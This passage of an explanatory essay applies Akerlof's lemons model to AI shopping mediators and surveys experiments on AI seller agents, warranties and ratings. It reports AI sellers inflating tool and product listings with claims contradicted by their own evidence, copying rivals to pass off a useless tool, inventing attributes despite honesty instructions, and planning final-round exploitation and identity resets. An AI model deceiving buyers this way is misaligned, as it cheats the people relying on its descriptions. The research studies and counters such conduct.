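# How AI mediators can exploit information gaps between sellers and buyers

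## Why hidden information lets one side of a trade gain at the other's expense

Information asymmetry means that one party to a trade knows something relevant that the other does not. The owner of a used car knows how often it has broken down, a mechanic knows whether the brakes need replacing, and a shopper knows the highest price they would pay for a coat. Economists began to model such gaps closely around 1970, partly to explain why some markets work badly or never appear, and partly to explain why guarantees, licences and brand names exist.

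Many trades with these information gaps now involve an AI mediator, meaning any AI system that stands between seller and buyer and describes, recommends, negotiates or concludes a trade. These systems write product listings, answer shoppers' questions, recommend goods, haggle over prices and sometimes place the order. A mediator can narrow the gap, since it can quickly read a thousand reviews and may find facts the seller would rather not disclose. It can also keep the gap open so that someone profits from it.

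Hidden information stops trades that would have made both sides better off, and it lets one side take money from the other. The best-known model in the field covers only the first harm, but changing one of its assumptions is enough to produce the second as well.

### Akerlof's used cars

The model comes from George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), an article about used cars. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001), which gave Akerlof a share of that year's economics prize, called the article probably the most important single contribution to the economics of information.

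People who buy a new car do not know whether it will be good or a "lemon", American slang for a bad car. After some months of driving, the owner has a good idea, but someone buying the car used does not. Because buyers cannot tell good used cars from bad ones, both sell for the same price. The owner of a good car therefore cannot get what it is worth and tends to keep it. Akerlof offered this as the reason a car loses so much of its price on leaving the showroom.

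In the numerical version, each car has a quality q, and qualities are spread evenly from 0 to 2, so the average is 1. An owner values a car at q in money, and a buyer values the same car at 1.5q. These are their reservation prices, the least the owner would accept and the most the buyer would pay. The difference, 0.5q, is the surplus, or total gain, from a trade, and the price determines how the two sides split it. Every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner, so every car ought to change hands.

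If everyone can see q and the buyers have enough money, every car is sold, and the gain averages 0.5 per car. Who gets that gain depends on how much money buyers have relative to the number of cars. In Akerlof's solution, a unit of quality costs 1 when buyers are short of cash, so they get the whole gain, and 1.5 when they have plenty, so the owners get it.

If buyers cannot see q, they can judge a car only by the average quality of the cars on offer. At a price p, an owner sells only if the car is worth no more than p to them, so the cars on offer have qualities from 0 to p and average p/2. Buyers can work this out, and they value the average car at 1.5 × p/2, or 0.75p. That is less than p at any price, so nobody buys. Raising the price above 2 does not help, because all the cars are then on offer but their average quality is 1, which a buyer values at 1.5.

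If every car were for sale, a buyer's fair price would be 1.5. At that price, the owners of the best quarter of the cars withdraw them, because those cars are worth more than 1.5 to the people who drive them. The remaining cars average 0.75 and are worth 1.125 to a buyer, so the price falls to 1.125. More owners then withdraw, and the price falls to about 0.84, then to 0.63. Each step takes a quarter off the price and drives out the best of the remaining cars, until none are left. Economists call it adverse selection when good products leave a market because buyers cannot tell them from bad ones.

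Akerlof points out that trade would continue if owners knew as little as buyers. An owner would expect quality 1 and a buyer would value that at 1.5, so they would agree on a price in between. When owners know more, buyers stay away because the average purchase would lose them money. Akerlof gave buyers linear utility, meaning that they do not mind risk, to keep risk aversion out of the result.

The total collapse of trade in Akerlof's car market is an extreme case. Three journals rejected the article, and referees at one objected that if it were right, nobody could trade anything. But the collapse depends on the numbers in the example, which Akerlof called a "finger exercise". If the worst car had quality 0.5 instead of 0, cars of quality up to 1.5 could sell at a price of 1.5, and only the best third would stay off the market. If buyers valued cars at more than twice what owners did, every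 car would sell. Real markets also have guarantees and brand names, which Akerlof lists as counterweights. In practice, we should therefore expect less trade and lower quality, with the best goods missing from the market.

### From a lost trade to a cheated buyer

In this model, buyers expect lemons and don't buy, so the harm is the lost gain from trade, 0.5 per car. Exploitation means using an information advantage to get terms the other side would have refused or bargained down if it had known the same information. The lost gain isn't exploitation because no trade takes place, so neither side gets any terms from the other.

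Akerlof saw that the cost of dishonesty includes both the amount by which sellers cheat buyers and the loss of the honest business that dishonest dealing drives away. His model measures only the lost business. To measure the cheating, one has to change the model's assumption about what the buyer believes.

A trusting buyer might reason that cars average quality 1, that such a car is worth 1.5 to them, and that 1.5 is therefore a fair offer. The buyer is right about the average but overlooks which owners will accept. At 1.5, only owners of cars with quality up to 1.5 will sell, and those cars average 0.75. The buyer values such a car at 1.125 but has paid 1.5, and so loses 0.375 on average. The owner receives 1.5 for a car that was worth 0.75 to them on average, a gain of 0.75. Half of that gain is surplus from moving the car to someone who values it more, and the other half is the buyer's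 loss.

Each buyer's result depends a good deal on luck, which the average doesn't show. A third of these buyers get a car of quality above 1 and come out ahead, while the other two thirds lose 0.75 on average. A seller in this market could truthfully point to many satisfied customers.

The same arithmetic works for any belief. A buyer who expects average quality m will pay up to 1.5m, and if that price is no higher than 2, the expected loss is 0.375m. The table gives some cases, assuming buyers bid the full 1.5m.

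| Average quality the buyer expects | Price | Share of cars on offer | Average quality received | Worth to the buyer | Buyer's loss | Owner's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (expects lemons) | no trade | none | – | – | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 37.5% | 0.375 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.375 |
| 1 (trusts the average) | 1.50 | 75% | 0.75 | 1.125 | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| 2 (believes every car is the best) | 3.00 | 100% | 1 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 2.00 |

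Akerlof's outcome is the top row. In every row below it, the market depends on misplaced trust, and anyone who can raise m moves money from buyers to sellers. An AI mediator matters most here because it acts directly on m when it writes the listing or answers a question like "is this one reliable?" It can do this without narrowing or widening the information gap.

When buyers are trusting, more cars sell (three quarters in the third row, against none in the first), and the total gain to buyers and sellers is higher too. Anyone who judged mediators by the number of sales, or even by total surplus, would therefore rank one that inflates expectations above one that stays silent. The better comparison is with a mediator that tells each buyer the true quality of each car. Then all the cars sell, the gain reaches its full 0.5 per car, and no buyer pays more than the car is worth to them.

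### When the buyer finds out

This kind of trust should fade with experience. Suppose that after each round of purchases, buyers lower their expectations to the average quality they received in that round. Expected quality then falls from 1 to 0.75 to 0.56, and the price falls from 1.5 to 1.125 to 0.84. Akerlof's market unravels in the same sequence, but here buyers lose money at every step. A person who bought one car in each round would lose 0.375, then 0.28, then 0.21, and 1.5 in total if the rounds continued forever. On this account, exploitation is adverse selection while buyers are still learning, and their losses depend on how fast they learn.

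That speed depends on the good. Economists sort goods by when a buyer can judge them:

- A *search good* shows its quality before purchase. The colour of a chair or the size of a memory card needs no trust in the seller, only a look.
- An *experience good* shows its quality in use. Most of what matters about a used car is of this kind, as is the taste of a restaurant meal.
- A *credence good* is one whose quality or necessity the buyer cannot judge even after buying it. A patient who recovers after an operation may never learn whether they needed it.

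The gap hardly exists for a search good. Buyers of an experience good correct their beliefs, but only if they buy again or tell others. Akerlof's example is the chain restaurant, which in the United States most often stands on a highway between cities. Its customers are passing through and know nothing about the local cooks, while local people know them and can usually find something they prefer. Buyers of a credence good get no such correction, so the buyer in the third row of the table could lose 0.375 on every purchase indefinitely without seeing a reason to stop.

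The same good can change class depending on how it is sold. A shopper can feel the cloth of a coat in a shop, but online has only a photograph and a written description, and learns how the cloth feels when the parcel arrives. Buying online therefore makes the coat an experience good. Whoever writes the description can influence the shopper's judgment of the cloth in a way that nobody could when the shopper was able to feel it.

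In the cases so far, the hidden fact is a quality that existed before the trade. A different problem, called hidden action or moral hazard, arises when one party can't see what the other does after the deal. An insured driver may take less care, for example, or a garage may bill for a new part and refit the old one. Writing about medical insurance, Akerlof noted that Kenneth Arrow's 1963 article stressed moral hazard without explicitly making the point about adverse selection. The two problems need different measures. Inspecting a car before purchase addresses hidden quality, but it doesn't stop a garage from skimping on repairs next month. Preventing that requires someone to watch the work, or payment that depends on the result.

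Delegating a purchase to software can involve both hidden quality and hidden action. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, treat the user as a principal, someone who hands a task to an agent they can observe only imperfectly, and trace moral hazard and adverse selection to that limited view. When choosing an AI system, the user cannot easily tell how well it will serve them (hidden quality). Once it is running, the user does not see which offers it passed over, or why (hidden action). An AI mediator therefore adds an information gap between the buyer and the mediator to the one that already existed between buyer and seller.

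### What the buyer knows

Sellers can also be the side that knows less. Akerlof's first application after cars was medical insurance for people over 65. Here the buyer knows more than the insurer, whereas in the car market the seller knows more. As the premium rises, the people who still apply are increasingly those who are sure they will need treatment, so there may be no premium at which an insurer can afford to sell. Akerlof cites a 1956 American survey in which 63% of people aged 45 to 54 had hospital insurance, compared with 31% of those over 65.

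In ordinary shopping, the buyer's main secret is their willingness to pay, or reservation price. Akerlof's model omits this secret because all its buyers value quality alike. Suppose instead that both sides can see that a car has quality 1. The owner will accept 1 or more, the buyer will pay up to 1.5, and neither knows the other's limit. A seller who learns the buyer's limit can ask 1.49 and refuse to go lower, while a buyer who learns the owner's minimum can offer 1.01 and refuse to go higher.

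Either case falls under the "or bargained down" part of the definition of exploitation. The buyer who pays 1.49 still gains 0.01 and would not undo the trade, but they would have pushed for a lower price if they had known that the owner would accept 1. This is a milder wrong than selling someone a car for more than it is worth to them. Some economists would hesitate to call it a wrong at all, since the trade happens either way and only the division of the surplus changes. However, it still costs the buyer up to 0.49 of the 0.5 surplus.

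Buyers gain when a product's quality is revealed, but they lose when their willingness to pay is revealed, because the seller can then charge closer to that limit. Whether more transparency helps buyers therefore depends on which information is revealed and to whom. An AI mediator that learns a shopper's budget to find them a suitable product also holds the information a seller would most like to have.

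### Where an AI mediator can stand

A mediator can occupy three positions, and the data within its reach differ in each.

A *seller agent* acts for the seller. It may write the listing, run the chat window on a shop's website or negotiate with customers. In principle it can use all the seller's information, including costs, stock levels, return rates, known defects and the lowest acceptable price. It has little information about the buyer at first but gains more from the buyer's questions. For example, a buyer who asks whether a heater can arrive by tomorrow suggests that they need it urgently, which may weaken their bargaining position.

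The *buyer agent* is the reverse case. It acts for the buyer and may have access to the buyer's budget, needs, past purchases and means of payment. It has only the product information that sellers and reviewers have made public, so product quality is as hidden from it as from a human buyer, though it can search for longer and retain more of what it finds. It also holds the buyer's reservation price whenever it communicates with a seller's software.

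A *shopping assistant* advises the buyer, but the retailer, platform or AI company that runs it has interests of its own. The operator can often see information about both buyers and sellers: what the shopper typed, what they bought before, what thousands of similar shoppers paid, which products were returned, and which sellers pay for prominence. Retailers have good reason to build these assistants. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) cites an estimate by the consulting firm Kearney that Amazon's assistant supported $12 billion of additional sales in 2025, and a statement by Walmart that users of its assistant Sparky spend 35% more per order than the average customer. The Walmart figure does not show that Sparky makes people spend more, because people who already planned to place large orders may be more likely to ask for help.

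The merchant in Akerlof's article resembles the shopping assistant's operator. A merchant who can recognise good cars and guarantee them can buy from owners and sell to buyers who would otherwise have stayed away, and may earn as much as the whole difference between the two sides' reservation prices. On an average car that is 0.5, the entire surplus. Akerlof gives a harsher example, the village moneylender in India, who charged 15, 25 or even 50% while the large city banks had prime rates of 6 to 10%. Competition did not bring the moneylender's rate down, because an outsider who lent in the village without knowing the borrowers would attract the worst of them and lose money. Knowledge that makes trade possible can therefore also keep rivals out. Akerlof warned that private institutions that arise to deal with hidden quality can become concentrations of power, and a platform with years of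 data on buyers and sellers fits that description fairly well.

It is often hard to tell which position a product occupies. Meta's assistant Muse, which appeared in September 2026, looks like a buyer agent because it takes a shopper's instructions and completes the order. But people use it for free, and Meta hopes to cover its running costs from transaction fees when Muse checks out, as Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*. A company that earns on purchases has an interest in the shopper buying something, though this is not evidence that Muse acts on that interest. Stocker and Lehr use the term "shadow principals" for parties other than the user, such as the developer or an advertiser, whose aims may also shape what the software does. They call a system that appears to serve the user while favouring these parties a "double agent". They add that the better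 an agent serves people, the more they will trust it and the more exposed they will be if it stops doing so. They also allow that buyers' bots could strengthen consumers' position by finding cheaper offers and switching between platforms. Their essay contains no measurements, and they think the effects will vary too much between markets to forecast reliably.

As of late 2026, shoppers use AI widely to look and compare, but very rarely to pay. Wahba reports that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, while 23% trust it to handle transactions. Surveys of shoppers' intentions disagree. *Half of holiday shoppers plan to use AI this season* (Zeller, 2026) reports the National Retail Federation's finding that half of holiday shoppers planned to use it, while *Tech companies want AI to shop for you* (Sataua, 2026) describes a Bank of America survey in which 72% of Americans did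 not plan to. What people did is more informative. AI-generated traffic to US retail websites rose 91% in a year by Adobe's count, but agents made less than 1% of the transactions between Black Friday and Cyber Monday, according to International Business Times' *AI Shopping Agents Took Black Friday by Storm* (2026). Landymore writes that the payment company Stripe recorded $20 million in orders from AI agents over those days, against $40 billion in total payments over the same shopping period of 2025, or about one dollar in two thousand. Distrust may not be the only reason agents buy so little. When Visa sent 22 agents shopping for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or even a suitable suggestion, by Wahba's account. Agent orders are still growing fast. *Agentic BFCM* (2026), by the fraud-prevention company Forter, reports that agent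 orders across the company's own network of merchants that week were 197 times their level in the 2025 peak season. For now, though, nearly every shopper who consults an AI system still makes the purchase themselves, so the system influences the trade through what the shopper believes when they buy.

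## How AI-written listings hide product quality, and what restores trust

Shoppers who have never handled a product judge it mostly by its listing, which sellers can now have an AI system write. Sellers exaggerated long before AI, but a seller's AI agent can read every competing listing, see which ones sell, and rewrite its own text as often as the platform allows. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show how this can hide product quality, and some also test ways to make listings believable again.

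### Claims that cost nothing

Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it takes no money or effort and the receiver cannot check it. Such a message can still be useful when both sides want the same outcome. For example, a dinner guest who says they are vegetarian has no reason to lie. Product listings are different because every seller wants the sale, so the seller of a bad product gains from making the same claims as the seller of a good one.

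Suppose six of ten products on sale work, and at first only the sellers of those six write "tested and reliable". A buyer who looks for these words is sure to get a working product. Once the seller of one dud copies them, the buyer's chance falls to six in seven. When all four have copied them, it is six in ten, the same as picking blindly. Each of the four gained by copying, since nobody was buying from them before. The other six sellers cannot recover by adding new phrases, because the four can copy those as well. Buyers then cannot use the listings to tell working products from duds, which is the position Akerlof's car buyers start in.

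This argument shows what sellers stand to gain, but it takes an experiment to find out whether AI systems would write listings this way and how far they would go.

### Ten tools competing for 360 questions

*Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative test, run in late September 2026. The products were data tools, which are programs sold on an online store called Apify that fetch facts from Amazon or Instagram, such as a product's price or an account's follower count. AI agents are natural customers for them. Ten tools competed to supply Amazon data and ten to supply Instagram data. Vendors present the first ten as Amazon data tools, but they do different jobs. Two fetch product pages, others cover only search results, bestseller lists or reviews, and one is a database of sellers' contact details.

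Before opening the market, the researchers ran every tool on 30 products or accounts per platform and recorded which of 12 facts, or "fields", it returned. This gave them 360 questions per platform, and they knew which tools could answer each one. A false claim therefore led a buyer to a tool that really could not answer, whereas in most experiments with AI sellers the experimenter decides what is true of an imaginary product. On Amazon, the best tool could answer 92% of the questions and four tools could answer none. Picking a tool at random would have succeeded 28% of the time, and always picking a suitable tool where one existed would have succeeded 98% of the time. On Instagram, these figures were 35% and 94%.

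The buyers were two AI coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. For each question, the buyer agent saw ten tool descriptions of at most 300 characters each, in random order and under random code names, and had to choose one tool. Each tool had its own seller agent, which had the vendor's original description, the inputs the tool accepts and one real record of its output. The seller agent could also see every current description and how often buyers had chosen each tool in the previous round. Its only stated objective was to be selected more often in the next round, and its instructions didn't mention honesty or exaggeration.

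In each market, a single AI model ran all ten sellers. The researchers tested five models in this role: Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They ran each model with each of two buyer agents on each of two platforms, for a total of 20 markets. The first round used the vendors' own descriptions. The seller agents could rewrite these before each of the 19 remaining rounds.

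Tang and colleagues counted false claims in two ways, to separate dishonesty from inaccuracy:

- An *unsupported claim* names a field that is missing from the output record in the seller agent's hands. The seller's own evidence contradicts the claim, so this count measures honesty.
- An *overclaimed field* is one that the tool returns for fewer than half of the 30 targets, whatever the seller knew. This count measures accuracy.

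A seller agent could overclaim in good faith if its sample record contained a field that the tool rarely returns. The honesty measure also relies on one record, so a field it treats as unsupported may appear for other products. Two of the tools never produced a usable record, so any field their sellers named counted as unsupported. A language model did the counting, and a second model from another company agreed with it on at least 97% of the decisions in a random sample.

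In all 20 markets, the descriptions ended up listing more fields than the vendors' originals. The researchers call this toolflation, by analogy with money that loses value as more of it circulates. Under four of the models the increase was small. On Amazon, the average description went from 0.4 overclaimed fields to between 0.9 and 1.6, and unsupported claims hardly increased. Under Gemini 3.8 Flash, the average reached 5.6 overclaimed fields, and about half of a description's fields were missing from the record its seller agent had seen. Most of the research team works at Google, which makes that model, so bias against it is unlikely to explain this result.

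The table gives the share of questions for which the buyer chose a tool that could answer, and the share of all choices that went to the most capable tool. Figures are averages over the last five rounds, except in the top row.

| Who wrote the descriptions | Amazon: buyer success (Claude Code / Codex) | Amazon: choices going to the best tool | Instagram: buyer success (Claude Code / Codex) | Instagram: choices going to the best tool |
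|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vendors | about 88% / 89% | 63% | 74% / 80% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 92% / 91% | 70% | 92% / 78% | 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93% / 83% | 49% | 89% / 92% | 65% |
| Grok 4.6 | 94% / 89% | 47% | 93% / 90% | 43% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90% / 87% | 21% | 75% / 75% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 31% / 29% | 11% | 40% / 40% | 16% |

With Gemini 3.8 Flash selling, buyers' success fell from 89% to about 30% on Amazon, close to random picking. On Instagram it fell from 77% to 40%. Buyers kept their success rate under the other four models, and it rose in 11 of those 16 markets. With Claude Code buying on Instagram, it rose from 74% to around 90% under three of the models, because fuller lists of fields helped the buyer match tools to questions. Some of what looks like sales talk is therefore useful information, which a rule against "optimised" listings would also remove.

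The vendor of the best tool fared worse than the buyers. In seven of the ten combinations of seller model and platform, that tool's share of choices fell by at least ten percentage points. The clearest case was DeepSeek selling on Amazon, where the best tool kept only a third of its former share, while buyers did about as well as before because they chose other capable tools instead. These averages also hide wide differences between buyers. With GPT-5.6 Sol selling on Amazon, the best tool ended with 90% of Claude Code's choices and 8% of Codex's.

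### Why buyers took whatever came first

The database of sellers' contact details cannot answer any of the 360 questions. In the market where Gemini 3.8 Flash sold to Claude Code, the database's seller agent at first described it fairly accurately, and no buyer chose it. From round four, the agent presented it as a product scraper, copying the opening sentence and list of fields from tools that actually fetch product pages. Buyers then began to select it, up to 53 times a round. In rounds eight and fourteen, the agent went back to describing a seller database, and the selections stopped until it copied the product scrapers again. When the other four models sold to Claude Code, the same tool ended the run with an accurate description and no selections. Claude Opus 5's description began with "SELLERS/SUPPLIERS, not products".

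Other sellers copied too, and in one Amazon round six of them used the same opening sentence as the product scraper they had imitated. A buyer agent facing ten near-identical descriptions could tell them apart only by their order in the list. Buyers took the first tool for 61–79% of the questions, compared with 8–25% in the milder markets. A buyer who ignored position would have done so 10% of the time. Since the researchers shuffled the list for every question, taking the top entry amounted to choosing at random. Between a quarter and two fifths of the choices went to tools that answer almost nothing.

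An ordinary shop does not shuffle its listings. If buyers behaved the same way there, whoever sets the order would decide most of the sales once the descriptions no longer helped them judge quality.

Unlike Akerlof's buyers, these buyers could not stay out of the market, because their instructions required them to call one of the tools. Trade continued at full volume, so the buyers bore the loss, as a trusting car buyer does.

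These markets lacked much of the information buyers normally use to judge a listing. The buyer agents saw no prices, vendor names or usage counts, and were told that every tool cost the same. Tang and colleagues had good reasons for this, since competition on price is a separate mechanism, and names and counts would have let buyers choose by reputation. With all of that held fixed, only the text could explain a change in the buyers' success. But a vendor with a known name has future sales to lose, and a price can also be informative, for example when a vendor charges only for answers that arrive. Each question also opened a new session with no memory of earlier ones, so a buyer agent could not learn from its losses that a tool had no answer to give.

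The fall to 30% therefore seems to show what can happen when a buyer has only the listing to go on. This is close to the position of someone buying once from an unknown seller, but far from that of a company that rents the same tool every day. The same model always ran all ten sellers, so these markets don't show what happens when one seller inflates its listings and the other nine are restrained. Real markets will be mixed, so testing this seems the most useful next experiment.

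### Asking sellers to be honest

The simplest remedy is to tell the seller agent not to exaggerate. Tang and colleagues tried this in shorter runs on Amazon, with Claude Code buying, by adding one sentence that began "Describe only what your tool actually returns". With Gemini 3.8 Flash selling, buyers' success over rounds five to nine was 94%, compared with 41% under the original instruction, and unsupported claims fell from 3.9 per description to 0.8. Telling the seller agents instead that their revenue depended entirely on being selected lowered success to 30%. GPT-5.6 Sol's honesty as a seller was about the same under all three instructions.

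Adding one sentence to the instructions therefore repaired the worst market in the study. But the vendor writes the instructions, and a vendor who profits from inflated claims has little reason to include that sentence. It also doesn't work everywhere. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, built markets from the catalogues of 3,350 real brands and showed each seller agent its rivals' listings but only some of its own product's true attributes. The agent could repeat those attributes or add others. When agents were under pressure to beat the competition, 63–80% of the attributes they added had no basis in the product's record, even though their instructions asked for honesty.

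Yang and colleagues then tried six wordings, including a strict order, an ethical appeal and a checklist. Under instructions to win at all costs, invented attributes still made up 43–93% of the additions. Only a warning that false claims would damage the seller's reputation made much difference, and only on two of the four models. The models rarely invented attributes when a product had no close rivals, but often did when many sellers offered nearly the same thing. This fits the cheap-talk argument, since a seller of an identical product can stand out only by adding words. The rates may be somewhat too high, because an attribute missing from a catalogue record could still be true of the product. The models were also older than those in *Toolflation* (the stronger two were GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash), which may partly explain why the studies' results differ.

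AI buyers offered little protection against padded listings. Yang and colleagues showed four models two listings for the same product, one honest and one padded with invented features. Three models chose the padded listing at least 95% of the time. The fourth chose it 80% of the time when it had one invented feature, and more often when it had several. The buyers had no ratings or other evidence to check the claims against, so choosing the longer list was defensible given the information they had.

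A company could also make its seller agent more deceptive without meaning to, by training it on what sells. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small open models write sales pitches for electronics, let 20 simulated customers choose between pairs of pitches, and trained the models on the winners. In one example, the untrained model's pitch for a watch case left out the material, while a trained version praised its "soft and flexible silicone", which the product description does not mention.

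The headline result is a 14% rise in deceptive marketing alongside a 6.3% gain in sales, but the two figures come from different training methods. The 14% rise is also small in absolute terms: misrepresentation went from 2.28% of pitches to 2.60%, or about three more in every thousand. The method that raised sales by 6.3% raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%. For the other model, misrepresentation rose from 0.91% to 1.43% with almost no gain in sales. Human readers preferred the trained model's text in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%), which confirms that the training made the pitches more persuasive, but too few pitches contained false claims for those claims to explain much of the effect. The increase in misrepresentation is worrying less for its size than because it happened even though nobody rewarded the models for lying.

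### What ratings can do

If instructions are unreliable, a platform can try to make false claims expensive. Ratings do this by reducing future sales for sellers who disappoint buyers.

That penalty arrives late and attaches to the seller's name, so sellers can avoid it in several ways. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, looked for these workarounds in TruthMarketTwin, a simulated shop in which AI agents both sell and buy. A seller can cheat before the first ratings appear, or build a good record on cheap goods and then use it to commit an expensive fraud. A seller with a bad record can return under a new name, and one who is about to leave has no reason to protect a record. When the researchers asked the seller agents about their plans, all of them intended to exploit the final round, and 63% showed an intention to restart under a new identity.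 Human sellers behave similarly before leaving. Lei and colleagues cite research on eBay in which negative feedback rose by 44% before sellers left the site.

AI can also distort what buyers learn from reviews. Quan and Shen studied 905 hotels on TripAdvisor and found that AI-written summaries of reviews were more positive than the reviews themselves, according to Holtz's discussion slides on the US Federal Trade Commission's website. Deserved complaints may therefore hurt a hotel less, even if no one has been dishonest.

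Yang and colleagues addressed a different weakness. Platforms usually see only complaints, and some complaints are mistaken, so a penalty proportional to complaints hurts honest sellers. Their alternative ignores complaints up to the rate an honest seller would attract by accident. It punishes complaints above that rate more heavily when the seller has a better reputation, because buyers check trusted sellers less. In simulation, honest sellers kept all their sales under this penalty but lost 4–11% under the others.

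Losing reputation and sales barely changed what the seller agents wrote until the researchers added a note, after each fall in an agent's reputation score, telling it to reconsider what might have caused the fall. Once the agents kept that note in memory, the share of invented attributes dropped by about 60 percentage points in the two models that had invented most, and by 17 and 34 points in the other two. Economic models of reputation assume that sellers connect lost sales with their own conduct, and that assumption may fail for AI sellers.

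### Putting money behind a claim

With a staked warranty, the seller deposits money when making a claim, gets it back if the claim holds, and loses it to the buyer if the claim proves false. Some papers call this a truth warrant. It stops the claim from being cheap talk because a dishonest seller loses the deposit, while an honest one only has cash tied up for a while.

Lei and colleagues write the seller's profit on one sale as

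profit = P(advertised quality) − C(true quality) − δ × E(advertised quality)

where P is the price, C the cost of production and E the deposit. The term δ is 1 if a buyer successfully challenges the claim and 0 otherwise. The price depends on what the seller advertises and the cost on what the seller actually makes, and the difference between the two is the reward for lying.

In their market a high-quality product costs $4 to make, sells for $8 and is worth $12 to the buyer. A low-quality one costs $2, sells for $3 and is worth $4. The deposit on a high-quality claim is $8, and a challenge costs the buyer $1.

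| Sale | Price | Cost | Deposit lost | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High quality, honestly sold | $8 | $4 | – | $4 | $4 |
| Low quality, honestly sold | $3 | $2 | – | $1 | $1 |
| Low quality sold as high, no warranty | $8 | $2 | – | $6 | −$4 |
| Low quality sold as high, with warranty, buyer challenges | $8 | $2 | $8 | −$2 | $3 |

Without a warranty, a seller earns $6 per unit by lying about quality and $4 by honestly selling a good unit. The gap is wider over a whole round, because the seller's $18 production budget covers either four good units or nine bad ones. Honesty therefore earns $16 a round, while lying earns $54.

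The deposit makes honest claims more profitable than false ones even if many buyers never complain. If a cheated buyer challenges with probability p, a false warranted claim earns 6 − 8p dollars on average, which is less than the honest $4 when p exceeds one quarter. A challenge costs the buyer $1 and pays $8 if the claim is false, so it is worthwhile for anyone who thinks the claim has more than a one-in-eight chance of being false.

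A dishonest seller can decline to post a deposit and still make the claim, so warranties work only if buyers avoid claims of high quality that come without one. In theory they should, because once all honest sellers post deposits, a missing deposit is a warning. Some evidence from human buyers supports this. Elfenbein, Fisman and McManus studied eBay sellers who claimed a link to charity in the months after Hurricane Katrina. According to the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, they found that unsupported claims had limited effects on buyers when other sellers made promises that buyers could verify.

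### Ratings alone against ratings with warranties

Lei and colleagues ran their market with ratings alone and then with ratings plus optional staked warranties. They tested each system five times, with ten sellers and ten buyers trading for ten rounds each time. All the buyers and sellers ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

| Average per run | Ratings alone | Ratings and warranties |
|---|---|---|
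| Transactions | 357 | 462 |
| Low quality sold as high | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Sellers' total profit | 1,234 | 1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | 776 | 1,485 |

With warranties, deceptive sales fell from about 13% of transactions to 3%, and both buyers and sellers did better. Payoffs cannot fully explain the improvement. Buyers had so much money that everything on offer sold, with or without a warranty, and bad ratings did not reduce a seller's profit. A seller interested only in profit would therefore have cheated on every sale under either system, leaving the warranty off. The agents cheated far less than that even with ratings alone. Warranties may have changed how the agents reasoned about the market, because the rules now mentioned deposits. Their written reasoning did shift from repairing damaged reputations to planning quality. The design also probably makes ratings look weaker than they are,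 because a badly rated seller could not lose customers the way a real shop would.

Further runs put the sellers under financial stress and let them exchange messages. With warranties, there were no deceptive sales when platform fees rose and an average of one per run when sellers were in debt. In a price war, warranties made little difference, with 8.0 deceptive sales against 9.8 under ratings alone. But the ratings-only markets in these runs had only 7 to 10 deceptive sales each, far below the earlier 45.8. The researchers do not establish why, though the messages between sellers are one possible cause. Deceptive sales thus fell more with a change in set-up that was not meant as a remedy than they had with warranties, which is a reason to trust the direction of these results more than their size. *Toolflation* also found that five models differed about tenfold in how often they contradicted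 their own evidence, so results from GPT-4o may not hold for other models.

In an earlier experiment with human buyers, *Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI* (Mehta, Nichols and colleagues, 2025) recruited 250 participants for about 5,000 rounds of sales and found that staked claims limited deception by seller agents. Lei and colleagues describe those sellers as driven by language models. However, they credit the same four researchers with an April 2025 working paper, *Truth Warrants Increase Economic Value and Accelerate Product Sales in Digital Marketplaces*, which also has 250 buyers and reports 5,208 rounds. Its seven sellers were scripted bots, including one that always cheated and another that was honest until the last round. If the two papers describe the same experiment, as the similar numbers suggest, it is good evidence of how people respond to warranties but doesn't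 test whether an AI seller would choose to cheat.

People did respond to the warranties. By the working paper's estimates, an unrated product in the market with warranties sold about 0.49 units a round if it had one and 0.19 if it did not, compared with 0.37 in the market that had only ratings. Products with warranties also made their first sale more than three rounds sooner than those without, which matters to a new seller with no ratings. Part of the gain came at the expense of sellers without warranties. That is how the mechanism should work if those sellers are dishonest, but an honest seller who cannot afford the deposit would also lose sales.

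Yet the human buyers ended up worse off than those who had only ratings. A warranted product cost 12 instead of 10, buyers had no more money than before, and total sales were 11.4% lower. Some buyers also challenged true claims, hoping to win the deposit, and lost their fee. Lei and colleagues' simulation leaves out the main cost that hurt these buyers, because its warranties add nothing to the price. A platform that introduces warranties will have to decide who pays for them, and competition between sellers may not keep the premium small.

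Platforms that can observe the product in use have a simpler option. Tang and colleagues propose that a tool store show, next to each description, its own records of the fields each tool has returned. Vendors would then no longer gain by listing fields their tools don't return. If showing the records were voluntary, the vendor of the best tool would show them first. Buyers would then think less of the remaining tools, which would give the next-best vendor a reason to show its records too, and this would continue until only the vendor of the worst tool withheld theirs. This approach suits software because it leaves a log every time it runs. A shop selling coats has no such log and would have to rely on returns and complaints.

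All of these remedies need someone to find out the truth after the sale. Both warranty experiments made that easy, because the buyer learned the true quality straight after paying and a faultless judge settled every challenge. Those conditions are realistic for a data tool that returns an empty field, but much less so for a credence good such as a vitamin pill, whose quality is hard to judge even after use. Nobody challenges the false claim, so the dishonest seller gets the deposit back and loses no money by offering the warranty.

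## Expert services where the buyer cannot check the work

Many expert services are also credence goods. A mechanic both finds the fault and sells the repair, so the customer depends on the seller to say what is needed. Many doctors, dentists and financial advisers also sell the services they recommend. AI systems now give such advice, write up and bill for experts' work, and advise the customers who pay for it.

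Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, use the garage to separate three frauds:

- *Undertreatment* is doing too little. The customer gets a bill and a car that still doesn't run properly.
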